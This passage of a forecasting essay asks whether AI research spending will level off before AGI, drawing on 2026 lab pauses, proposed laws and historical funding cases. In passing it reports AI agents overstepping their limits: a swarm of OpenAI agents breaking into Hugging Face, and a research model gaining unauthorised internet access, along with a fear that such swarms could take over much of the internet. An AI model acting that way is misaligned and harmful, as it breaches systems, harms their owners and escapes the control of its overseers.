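
### The appeal to slow down

By the summer of 2026, people inside the labs were also asking for limits. That July, a group of 1,224 AI workers signed a petition for regulation to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced development so that safety work could keep up. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no lab could slow down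 alone without falling behind its rivals. This is the same problem with agreements to slow that appeared earlier in the contest model.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) joined the call for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

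The essay proposes three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay also states that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

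Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also gave his support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Musk qualified his agreement, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they had developed, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. If labs did that, their research would cost as much as before but earn less, so they would need more outside money.

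Many supporters of pacing never wanted progress to be slower than it is today. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July letter and had in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today’s rate". If pacing in this sense succeeded, progress would be faster than it is now and budgets would probably be larger.

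### How investors and sceptics took it

Investors sold chip shares on the next trading day, September 14. SK Hynix fell more than 6% and Samsung 4%, and Micron was down almost 5% before the American market opened. 李 quotes Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, as saying that investors had priced in both strong demand and rapid technical progress, so the mere possibility of delay led them to take profits.

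Others disagreed with the sellers. Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X argued that the chief executives' support would not directly change spending on chips, power and data centers. If customers kept adopting AI while new capabilities arrived more slowly, companies could focus on earning money from what they had built. Gary Tan of Allspring doubted that the other companies would slow down at all.

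Some people suspected a commercial motive behind the warnings. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, suggested that they were hype meant to hide slowing growth. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the explanations people have offered, but takes Amodei's worries at face value. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a slowdown agreed by every lab would save them all money, but adds that public evidence does not establish cost pressure as the motive.

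Burry was right that growth was slowing, at least at Anthropic. The slowdown doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay, but his motive matters less than lab budgets for forecasting spending. A lab's budget would show whether it was cutting research to save money or only talking about slowing down for publicity.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced its first concrete measures on November 30, in a second essay. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that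 dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 were to follow. They came from the teams that advance capabilities, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9.

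Critics who want a much bigger slowdown found the measures tiny. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous models are six generations of Claude away. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months, though labs could use some of that time for other research.

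The effect on Anthropic's budget must be small. If pre-training takes a fifth of a lab's research compute and stops for six weeks with the machines left idle, the lab's research computing for the year would fall by about 2%, and it would still owe rent on the machines. Anthropic would have no reason to leave them idle, since it can lend them to customers or run other experiments. The hundred or so people who changed jobs are still paid.

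No published figure shows that any lab's research budget fell after September, but this is weak evidence so far. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include only 18 days after the essay, and no fourth-quarter results have appeared.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in one respect, by stopping work already under way. Altman said in July that the company had stopped training the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of all its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and each model needs a review before it passes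 from researchers to other staff and then to the public.

The September pause lasted 11 days. At OpenAI's estimated rate of research spending for 2026, 11 days cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion, probably mostly in rent and salaries that OpenAI owed anyway. Even if both pauses had stopped all research spending, the year's total would have been about 7% lower. OpenAI's research spending is on course to rise by 80% or more in 2026.

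The new reviews could matter more than the pauses. A review that delays every model by a month also delays the revenue from every model. OpenAI may have stopped for 11 days partly because it lost little by doing so. A six-month pause would be a much harder decision for a company whose revenue has just stalled.

### Laws that would limit development

A law could hold every American lab to the same pace, so none would have to fear slowing down alone. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which had passed. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model. Representative Lori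 Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

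None of these is likely to bind the labs soon. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and if a law like the SAFE AI Act passed in mid-2027, it would barely have taken effect by then. Abroad, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Hugging Face break-in was one shock, and another could change all of this within weeks.

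A law's effect on research spending would depend on what it limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and a rule on pace. For the pace rule, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, so regulators would block a model that passed a threshold without matching progress on safety. A compute cap would directly limit the largest item in a lab's research budget, whereas a threshold would not limit the budget and might raise it, because the lab would have to fund enough safety research to get its next model approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI published its own plan hours after Amodei's second essay. It relies on standards that companies agree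 among themselves and gives government no specific role.

A ban is the one measure that would almost certainly cut research spending, since investors would not pay for models that labs could never sell. It would also delay or prevent AGI by design, because a system that can do practically all human cognitive work would probably have the banned precursor traits. Spending would then level off before AGI was reached. A shortage of funds, by contrast, would leave labs free to reach AGI with what they already have.

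### Whether slower work costs less

Moving people and chips from capabilities to safety does not reduce research spending, since alignment experiments use the same machines and the researchers earn similar pay. Work on making models cheaper to run also counts as research. Some security work, such as fixing faults in office systems, might be recorded under a different category in the accounts, but it uses little compute.

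Suppose a lab spends $16 billion a year on capabilities and $4 billion on safety and efficiency, then freezes its capabilities budget. If it doubles safety and efficiency spending every year, its total research spending grows 20% in the first year and 33% in the second. If it instead raises safety and efficiency spending by half each year, the total grows 10% and then 14%, and has levelled off. So even a complete freeze on capabilities budgets might not make total spending level off, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has proposed one.

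A slowdown could still shrink research budgets by reducing revenue, though this would take longer to show. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its sales from recent models. If pacing rules stretched the time between models from a few months to a year, customers would have less reason to pay premium prices, and cheap open-weight models would catch up. Labs would then have less to spend on research of any kind. Their compute contracts would discourage cuts for a while, because they will want to use the compute they have promised to pay for.

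## Comparing earlier technologies

Evidence about the AI labs' own spending covers only a few years, so a forecaster may also ask how often funding for earlier ambitious technologies levelled off before they reached their goals. The usual method is to collect similar past cases, use the fraction in which funding levelled off as a starting estimate, and then adjust it for whatever makes AI unusual. Starting from that fraction helps because people who study one project closely tend to think it is special.

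It is hard to decide which earlier technologies are comparable to today's AI. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*), the historian Thomas Haigh compares two kinds of software that companies began selling at about the same time. Expert systems applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists, and relational databases stored information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. The market for expert systems collapsed, while relational databases became standard in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. A forecaster would expect investors to keep funding AI if it resembles databases, but to pull out if it resembles expert systems.

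### AI research in the 1970s

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council worried that AI research wasn't delivering the results researchers had promised, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess the work. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding research meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence.

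One of Lighthill's objections was about computing power. Many AI programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If there are ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) quotes Lighthill as writing that in theorem proving this growth rapidly cancelled out the advantages of faster computers. Today's labs face a similar problem, since under the scaling laws each equal improvement also multiplies the compute required. Unlike most of the improvements made in the 1970s, though, theirs have brought in customers.

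Historians disagree about how much funding AI research lost. Agar notes that people have long treated the report as a major cause of a dramatic slowdown in AI research, often called an "AI winter". Agar also found that the council had steered the apparently independent report from the start. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab in Edinburgh, and that no broad winter followed. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. This growth is good evidence of rising interest but weaker evidence about funding, because a field can attract new people while its biggest labs lose grants.

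In the United States, most AI money came from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that DARPA's funding of the three main university labs did not diminish much in the 1970s, although the agency demanded more tangible results. DARPA did end one program, on which it had spent $3 million a year for five years from 1971, to develop computers that could understand continuous speech. One of the resulting systems came close to the original targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had worked out the details of the test in advance. Managers who thought the program had failed did not fund the planned second five years.

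DARPA did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until 1984. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a general-purpose dictation program that grew directly out of the 1970s research. So funding stopped about two decades before anyone reached the goal, even though it was achievable. General machine intelligence, which had drawn Lighthill's criticism, was much further off.

Today's labs have far more sources of money than the Edinburgh lab, which depended heavily on one council. The council's adviser reached a verdict after 39 days of paid work. No single adviser could have that much influence over Anthropic's funding, because the company has paying customers, shareholders, lenders and suppliers that want it to keep buying chips.

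### The collapse of the late 1980s

The money returned in 1983, when DARPA began the Strategic Computing program, which it expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. Its supporters won the money partly by warning that Japan would overtake American computing. Private investors joined in, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The National Research Council gives these totals for federal spending on AI research, before inflation:

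| Year | Federal AI research funding ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | – |
| 1985 | 157 | 49% |
| 1986 | 252 | 60% |
| 1987 | 257 | 2% |
| 1988 | 274 | 7% |

Growth in federal funding was below 20% in both 1987 and 1988, so by the working definition it had levelled off by the end of 1988, when the total was still at its highest. The deepest cuts came around then. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that DARPA's main computing office cut its AI and robotics budget from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

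Politics caused the first part of the slowdown, which had little to do with whether AI was working. In December 1985 Congress and President Reagan agreed on a law that forced automatic spending cuts, and the computing office's share of Strategic Computing fell by almost a third within months.

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, believed that existing AI methods worked on small problems but would not scale to large ones. He thought more spending could not produce the missing ideas, and compared the effort to rowing to the Moon, which no number of rowers could do. DARPA abandoned its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Schwartz moved money into parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors and were improving quickly. Strategic Computing's total budget therefore peaked at $132 million in 1988, while its AI research was shrinking.

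In 2024, labs similarly moved money from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but they kept it within AI because they had another AI method that worked. In the late 1980s, the most promising use of the money was outside AI, so a general computing budget could grow while AI research shrank.

Customers were disappointed too. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, said that an expert system for configuring its machines and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Senator adds that the software often automated only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illness well, for example, was of little use to doctors, who spend most of their time on other tasks.

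That complaint is the closest parallel to the present, because AI agents also do much better on well-defined tasks than on whole jobs. The main difference is the size of the business. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 was about 380 times total federal spending on AI research in 1988, without adjusting for inflation. The makers of expert systems never had enough sales to replace government funding when it was withdrawn.

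### Self-driving cars

DARPA's vehicle never entered service, but the money also paid for research at Carnegie Mellon University that later work on self-driving cars built on. By the 2010s private companies were paying for that work. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*). By December 2024 GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise (Wessling 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*), an average of more than $1.2 billion a year.

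Most of the companies developing robotaxis gave up. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. Cruise continued, but paused its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged and injured a pedestrian. On December 10, 2024, General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

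General Motors had planned on $50 billion of revenue from Cruise by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Ending its funding for Cruise's robotaxis would save more than $1 billion a year, according to *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* (Panday, 2024). Six more years at that rate would have cost about $6 billion. If robotaxis had then brought in $50 billion a year at a 10% profit margin, a little over a year's profit would have covered that cost. General Motors must have thought its chance of success was low, or expected expansion to cost far more than it was already spending. Its stated reasons fit both explanations.

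General Motors' public promises gave little warning that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. For more than a year after Cruise paused its service, GM executives kept saying that the cars would soon return and that the company remained committed (Mathews, 2024). Similar statements from the backers of AI labs should carry little weight compared with the money they commit.

Alphabet's Waymo kept its funding. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that its cars now give more than half a million rides a week. They carry passengers without a driver on city streets, although Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure. So one company has built a useful driverless service, but nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

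It is harder to say whether the self-driving industry's total spending levelled off. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures, so outsiders can't see Waymo's yearly research budget. Waymo may have increased its spending by more than its rivals saved when they left. Google DeepMind's budget isn't public either, which makes total AI research spending hard to measure too.

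Alphabet is also the closest link between the two industries. Profits from its other businesses supported Waymo through years of losses, and Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind in the same way. General Motors also had other businesses and still gave up, so a rich parent company helps a lab only as long as it is willing to keep funding it.

Robotaxis and AI differ most in how much they earn before the technology is finished. A taxi that still needs a safety driver saves almost nothing on wages, so a robotaxi company has little to sell until the technology nearly works. General Motors went back to driver-assistance systems, which customers buy even though a person must stay in charge. AI labs already sell products that are useful under human supervision, and the revenue pays for much of their research.

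### Computer chips

Chip research has kept growing for half a century even though each improvement has become harder. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of a chip, meaning the number of components in a given area, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They separate growth into two parts:

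growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the growth that each researcher contributes. If transistor density keeps growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much as before. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the yearly decline in productivity at about 6.8%. To offset this, the chip industry needed about 7% more researchers each year, which compounds to an 18-fold increase over 41 years.

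AI most resembles chips in that its steady progress also seems to need inputs that keep multiplying. Falling productivity does not have to stop research as long as customers will pay for each improvement, as they did with chips. People bought faster chips for computers, then phones, then data centers, and the sales paid for the next generation. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in other industries.

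The cost of making the most advanced processors drove many companies out. More than a dozen made them in the early 2000s, but by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying. AI could follow the same path, so the closure of a lab or two would be weak evidence about total research spending.

The biggest difference is speed. An industry whose sales grow moderately can afford 7% more researchers every year. The table shows how long an 18-fold increase takes at different growth rates.

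| Growth in research per year | Time to grow 18-fold |
|---|---|
| 7.3% (chip industry) | 41 years |
| 20% (threshold for levelling off) | 16 years |
| 200%, or tripling (recent AI labs) | 2.6 years |

AI labs have thus been growing as much in less than three years as the chip industry did in four decades. Revenue can't grow that fast for long.

The table also makes it hard to count chips as a success for continued spending. Growth of 7% a year is far below the 20% threshold, and higher pay for researchers would add a few points at most. By the working definition, then, spending on chip research had levelled off for most of those decades, yet density kept doubling. AI could also keep improving for a long time with spending growing that slowly, though much more gradually than labs and investors now expect. Chipmakers were following a schedule with no final target, so nobody can say whether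 their money lasted until they reached the goal.

### The Apollo program

The Apollo program had a clear target, to land people on the Moon, and a single funder, the American government. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the government spent $309 billion (in 2025 dollars) on Apollo between 1960 and 1973. Earlier crewed flights and robotic Moon probes brought the total to $338 billion. Spending peaked in 1966, and the first landing came in 1969.

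Most of the money for Apollo was spent before the first Moon landing. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost up to that point at about $290 billion, which is 86% of the larger total or 94% of the smaller one. Spending therefore averaged about $30 billion a year through the 1960s and $5 billion to $12 billion a year afterwards, even though five of the six landings were still to come.

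Apollo's spending peaked early, as is normal for large engineering projects. NASA had to design, build and test its equipment before it could fly to the Moon, and the rockets and spacecraft took about 70% of Apollo's budget. Once the equipment worked, each further flight was much cheaper. Politics also limited the budget. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA received about 4.4% of federal spending at the 1966 peak, and The Planetary Society calls that level unsustainable. But NASA had enough money when it needed the most, and the government wound the program down after it met its objectives.

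By the working definition, Apollo's spending levelled off before the program reached its goal, since it fell in both 1967 and 1968. Spending fell because the most expensive work was nearly done, so the cuts were not a sign that the landing would fail.

AI labs also spend more on experiments and practice data than on final training runs. Most of their spending therefore comes before the last step, so a lab close to AGI might already have passed its peak spending. A slowdown just before AGI would then be a sign of success, although outsiders would find it very hard to tell it from a loss of confidence.

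An important difference between Apollo and AI research is that NASA knew roughly what it had to build, so it could plan a budget that rose and then fell. Nobody has a comparable plan for AGI, and so far labs that finish one model have immediately started a more expensive one.

The estimated research spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is roughly twice the Apollo program's yearly average before the Moon landing. But taxpayers funded Apollo without expecting a profit, so its budget could continue without revenue for as long as Congress approved it.

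### Counting the cases

The answer to "how often did spending level off first?" depends on how strictly a forecaster applies the definition.

| Case | Did spending level off before the goal? | Did the researchers reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1970s and 1980s | Yes | No |
| Self-driving cars | Unclear: most companies quit, but Waymo's spending isn't public | Partly: driverless taxis in some cities |
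| Computer chips | By the 20% rule, yes, though research kept growing | There was no final goal, but density kept doubling |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes |

In two of the four cases, AI research and Apollo, spending clearly levelled off before the goal was reached. That suggests a rough frequency of one in two, or three in four if chips count as well. AI research is the only clear case of money running out with the goal unreached, so the frequency of that outcome is one in four.

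A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of positive cases and two to the total number of cases, so that a handful of examples can't produce certainty. With four cases, one positive gives an estimate of 33%, two give 50% and three give 67%, so relabeling a single case moves the estimate by 17 percentage points. Even if the four were a random sample with two positives, a forecaster who began by treating every possible frequency as equally likely would put 90% probability on the true frequency being between about 19% and 81%.

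The four are not a random sample, either. People remember spectacular failures and triumphs but forget technologies that improved gradually with steady funding. Adding relational databases would make the list look more encouraging. Senator says a boom can end in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in a gradual settling into realistic uses; or in an "explosion", in which the technology transforms the world as its supporters hoped. Senator puts the internet, which is also missing from the list, in the last group, despite its difficulties after the hype of the late 1990s. A forecaster who found examples of all three endings still would not know which one AI will follow.

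The cases also overlap. DARPA paid for much of the AI research in both the 1970s and the 1980s, some of that research later helped self-driving cars, and better chips made all of it more practical. Counting the two AI collapses separately would give three positive cases out of five, but the second is hardly independent evidence. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, the count would go back to two out of four.

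Above all, none of these technologies had revenue that multiplied several times a year while the research was still under way, and none could do much of its own research. These two features make AI spending hard to predict. Rapid revenue growth could keep money flowing for longer than in any of the four cases, and AI that does research could bring the goal closer before the money slows. Four cases can justify a starting estimate near one in two, but direct evidence about the labs' revenue, returns and funding should easily change it.

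## Putting odds on which comes first

To estimate the odds, we can treat a levelling off in spending and the arrival of AGI as two events that could each happen in any year, and work out which is likely to happen first. This is better than a starting estimate based on earlier technologies, which leaves out everything known about today's labs.

### Two yearly rates

Suppose spending levels off at a rate of *a* per year and AGI arrives at a rate of *b* per year. In any one month, the chance of levelling off is about *a* ÷ 12 and the chance of AGI is about *b* ÷ 12. If one of them happens that month, the chance that it is levelling off is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). As long as the rates stay constant, every month gives the same answer, so

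chance that spending levels off first = a ÷ (a + b)

If the yearly rate is 10% for spending leveling off and 25% for AGI arriving, the chance that spending levels off first is 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. If the rate for AGI is only 5%, that chance rises to about 67%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so doubling both would bring both events closer without changing these odds.

A yearly rate differs slightly from the chance of an event within a year, and the difference grows when AGI seems close. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If the rate is constant, a 65% chance over the remaining 13 months implies a rate of about one per year, or an average wait of about a year. If the rate of levelling off is 10% a year, the chance that it comes before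 AGI is about 9%.

Even that is too high, because spending cannot meet the definition of levelling off for two years. The definition requires two consecutive years of growth below 20%, and research spending at OpenAI and Anthropic at least doubled in 2026. Multiplying the result by e^(−2b), the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, lowers the 29% to 17%, the 67% to 60%, and the 9% to about 1%. This step would be unnecessary if levelling off were dated from the start of the slow period.

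### Where the rates come from

No forecaster seems to have published a yearly chance that research spending will level off, so the 10% is an assumption. Earlier technologies give a rough check. Federal AI funding levelled off five years after Strategic Computing began, and Apollo's spending levelled off eight years after 1960. Two events in 13 years is about 15% a year, but this is too high as a general rate because it leaves out technologies whose funding kept growing.

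Forecasters can estimate particular threats to spending separately. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd's article for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, cites a February 2025 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 25% chance of China invading Taiwan before 2030, or about 6% a year. TSMC makes the leading AI chips in Taiwan, so an invasion would probably cut off most new chips. Spending might not flatten at once, though, since labs would pay more for existing chips.

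The labs' finances suggest that the chance of spending leveling off in a given year is very low now and will rise. Anthropic has the cash to keep increasing its spending through 2027, while OpenAI depends on investors. By the early 2030s, rapid growth will require more money than anyone can pay without enormous AI revenue.

The many forecasts of when AGI will arrive disagree widely. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged that he sometimes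 speaks urgently so that governments will pay attention. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with the slower forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

Surveys have given much later dates. A comment on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* cites one in which the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. In another, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, though that question includes physical work.

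Each forecast implies a yearly chance of reaching AGI. The table uses an assumed 10% yearly chance that spending levels off, starting now in one case and at the end of 2028 in the other.

| Forecast | AGI rate per year | Levelling off first, rate applies from now | Levelling off first, rate applies from end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI, 65% before 2028 | 1.0 | 9% | 1% |
| Minimal AGI, 50% by the end of 2028 | 0.30 | 25% | 14% |
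| AI with transformative effects, 40% by the end of 2029 | 0.16 | 38% | 28% |
| General AI, 50% by July 2033 | 0.09 | 53% | 44% |
| AGI, 50% by 2081 | 0.012 | 89% | 87% |

The middle row is Todd's estimate, and the July 2033 date is the Metaculus forecast that *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* quoted in September 2025. The probability ranges from 1% to 87% under the same spending assumption, so a forecaster should work hardest on the date of AGI.

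### Why the two rates move together

The formula treats levelling off and AGI as unrelated, but fast progress towards AGI delays levelling off, because a better model brings in revenue and makes investors more willing to pay for the next one. Levelling off can also delay AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists compute shortages among the reasons AGI might come late.

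A slowdown in the growth of research spending can affect whether spending levels off before AGI is reached. If growth drops from 200% to 40% a year, AGI probably comes later, so spending has more years in which to level off first. Once spending has levelled off, further delays to AGI can't change which came first.

The link also makes average rates misleading. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, AGI arrives at a rate of 45% a year and spending levels off at a rate of 4%. If it is slow, the rates are 5% for AGI and 16% for levelling off. The average rates are 25% and 10%, which give the 29% chance of levelling off first calculated earlier. But the chance is 8% if progress is fast and 76% if it is slow, for an average of 42%. A forecaster who uses a single best guess for each rate will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of levelling off first when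 AGI seems more likely.

Levelling off and reaching AGI become harder to separate as budgets grow. 80,000 Hours calculates that if frontier AI revenue, now about $100 billion a year, keeps tripling, it will approach $10 trillion around 2030. It suggests that AI earning that much would be close to AGI. Labs that were still tripling their research budgets in 2030 would need revenue on roughly that scale. Growth of 30% or 40% a year requires much less revenue, so spending could keep growing for years without AGI.

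### Soon or much later

Todd's 2025 article argued that investment in computing power and research could not keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. By about then, therefore, either AI would become good enough to speed up its own development or progress would slow. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year would be highest in the next few years and fall afterwards.

His updated version for 80,000 Hours describes the limits on growth in computing power. Training a model with a hundred times more compute than the largest ones planned for 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, which labs could afford only if AI were earning trillions. AI chips already use around half of TSMC's most advanced production, so their output cannot keep growing by taking capacity from phones. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might be able to support only 20% annual growth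 in chip production from 2029. With chips also becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with roughly tripling each year now.

The supply of researchers also limits progress. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that growth many times. Todd estimates that progress that now takes two years would take three to five if growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply.

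He gives about 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" ends with 2029, the rate is about 16% a year until then and 12% a year from 2030 to 2035. That fall is smaller than his argument suggests, and most of the drop would come after 2035.

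Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) implies a much steeper drop. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training system grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while its cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought no one would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once budgets stop rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

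By his figures, growth in computing power could slow from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, or from about 1.8 doublings a year to about one every two years. If each doubling has the same chance of producing AGI, that slowdown would cut the yearly chance of AGI from 16% to about 4%. If spending has a 10% chance of levelling off each year, the chance that it does so before AGI arrives would rise from 38% to 70%.

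Nesov's calculation is probably too pessimistic about growth after 2030. A commenter on the essay argues for growth of 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would keep expanding, and at that rate the 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nesov also questioned whether reinforcement learning could create new abilities or only bring out those a model already had, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 make the second view hard to defend. He has since described a milder slowdown in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, where he expects the number of parameters (a model's numerical settings) in the largest models to have grown tenfold from 2025 to 2026, and to need two years for the next tenfold increase and four for the one after.

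AI that does research could cancel the slowdown. Todd thinks enough automation might produce three to five years of progress in less than one year. Nesov agrees that AI systems may soon build their successors, but expects them to learn slowly, because they would still learn some essential things only when a new model was trained. If he is right, automated research would raise the chance of AGI after 2030 without making AGI immediate.

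If money is the limit, the soon-or-much-later argument nearly determines which comes first. Either AGI arrives while budgets are growing quickly, or spending levels off and AGI comes afterwards. The order then depends on whether AGI arrives by about 2030, which has a roughly 40% chance on Todd's numbers. But if chips are the limit, rising prices could keep spending in dollars growing, so the chance of levelling off first is lower than the remaining 60%.

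### How formal models treat spending

Formal models of AI progress must assume how spending will grow, and that assumption largely determines whether spending can level off before artificial general intelligence is reached. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing it with the computing done by human brains and by evolution. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. After that, spending would grow only as fast as the economy.

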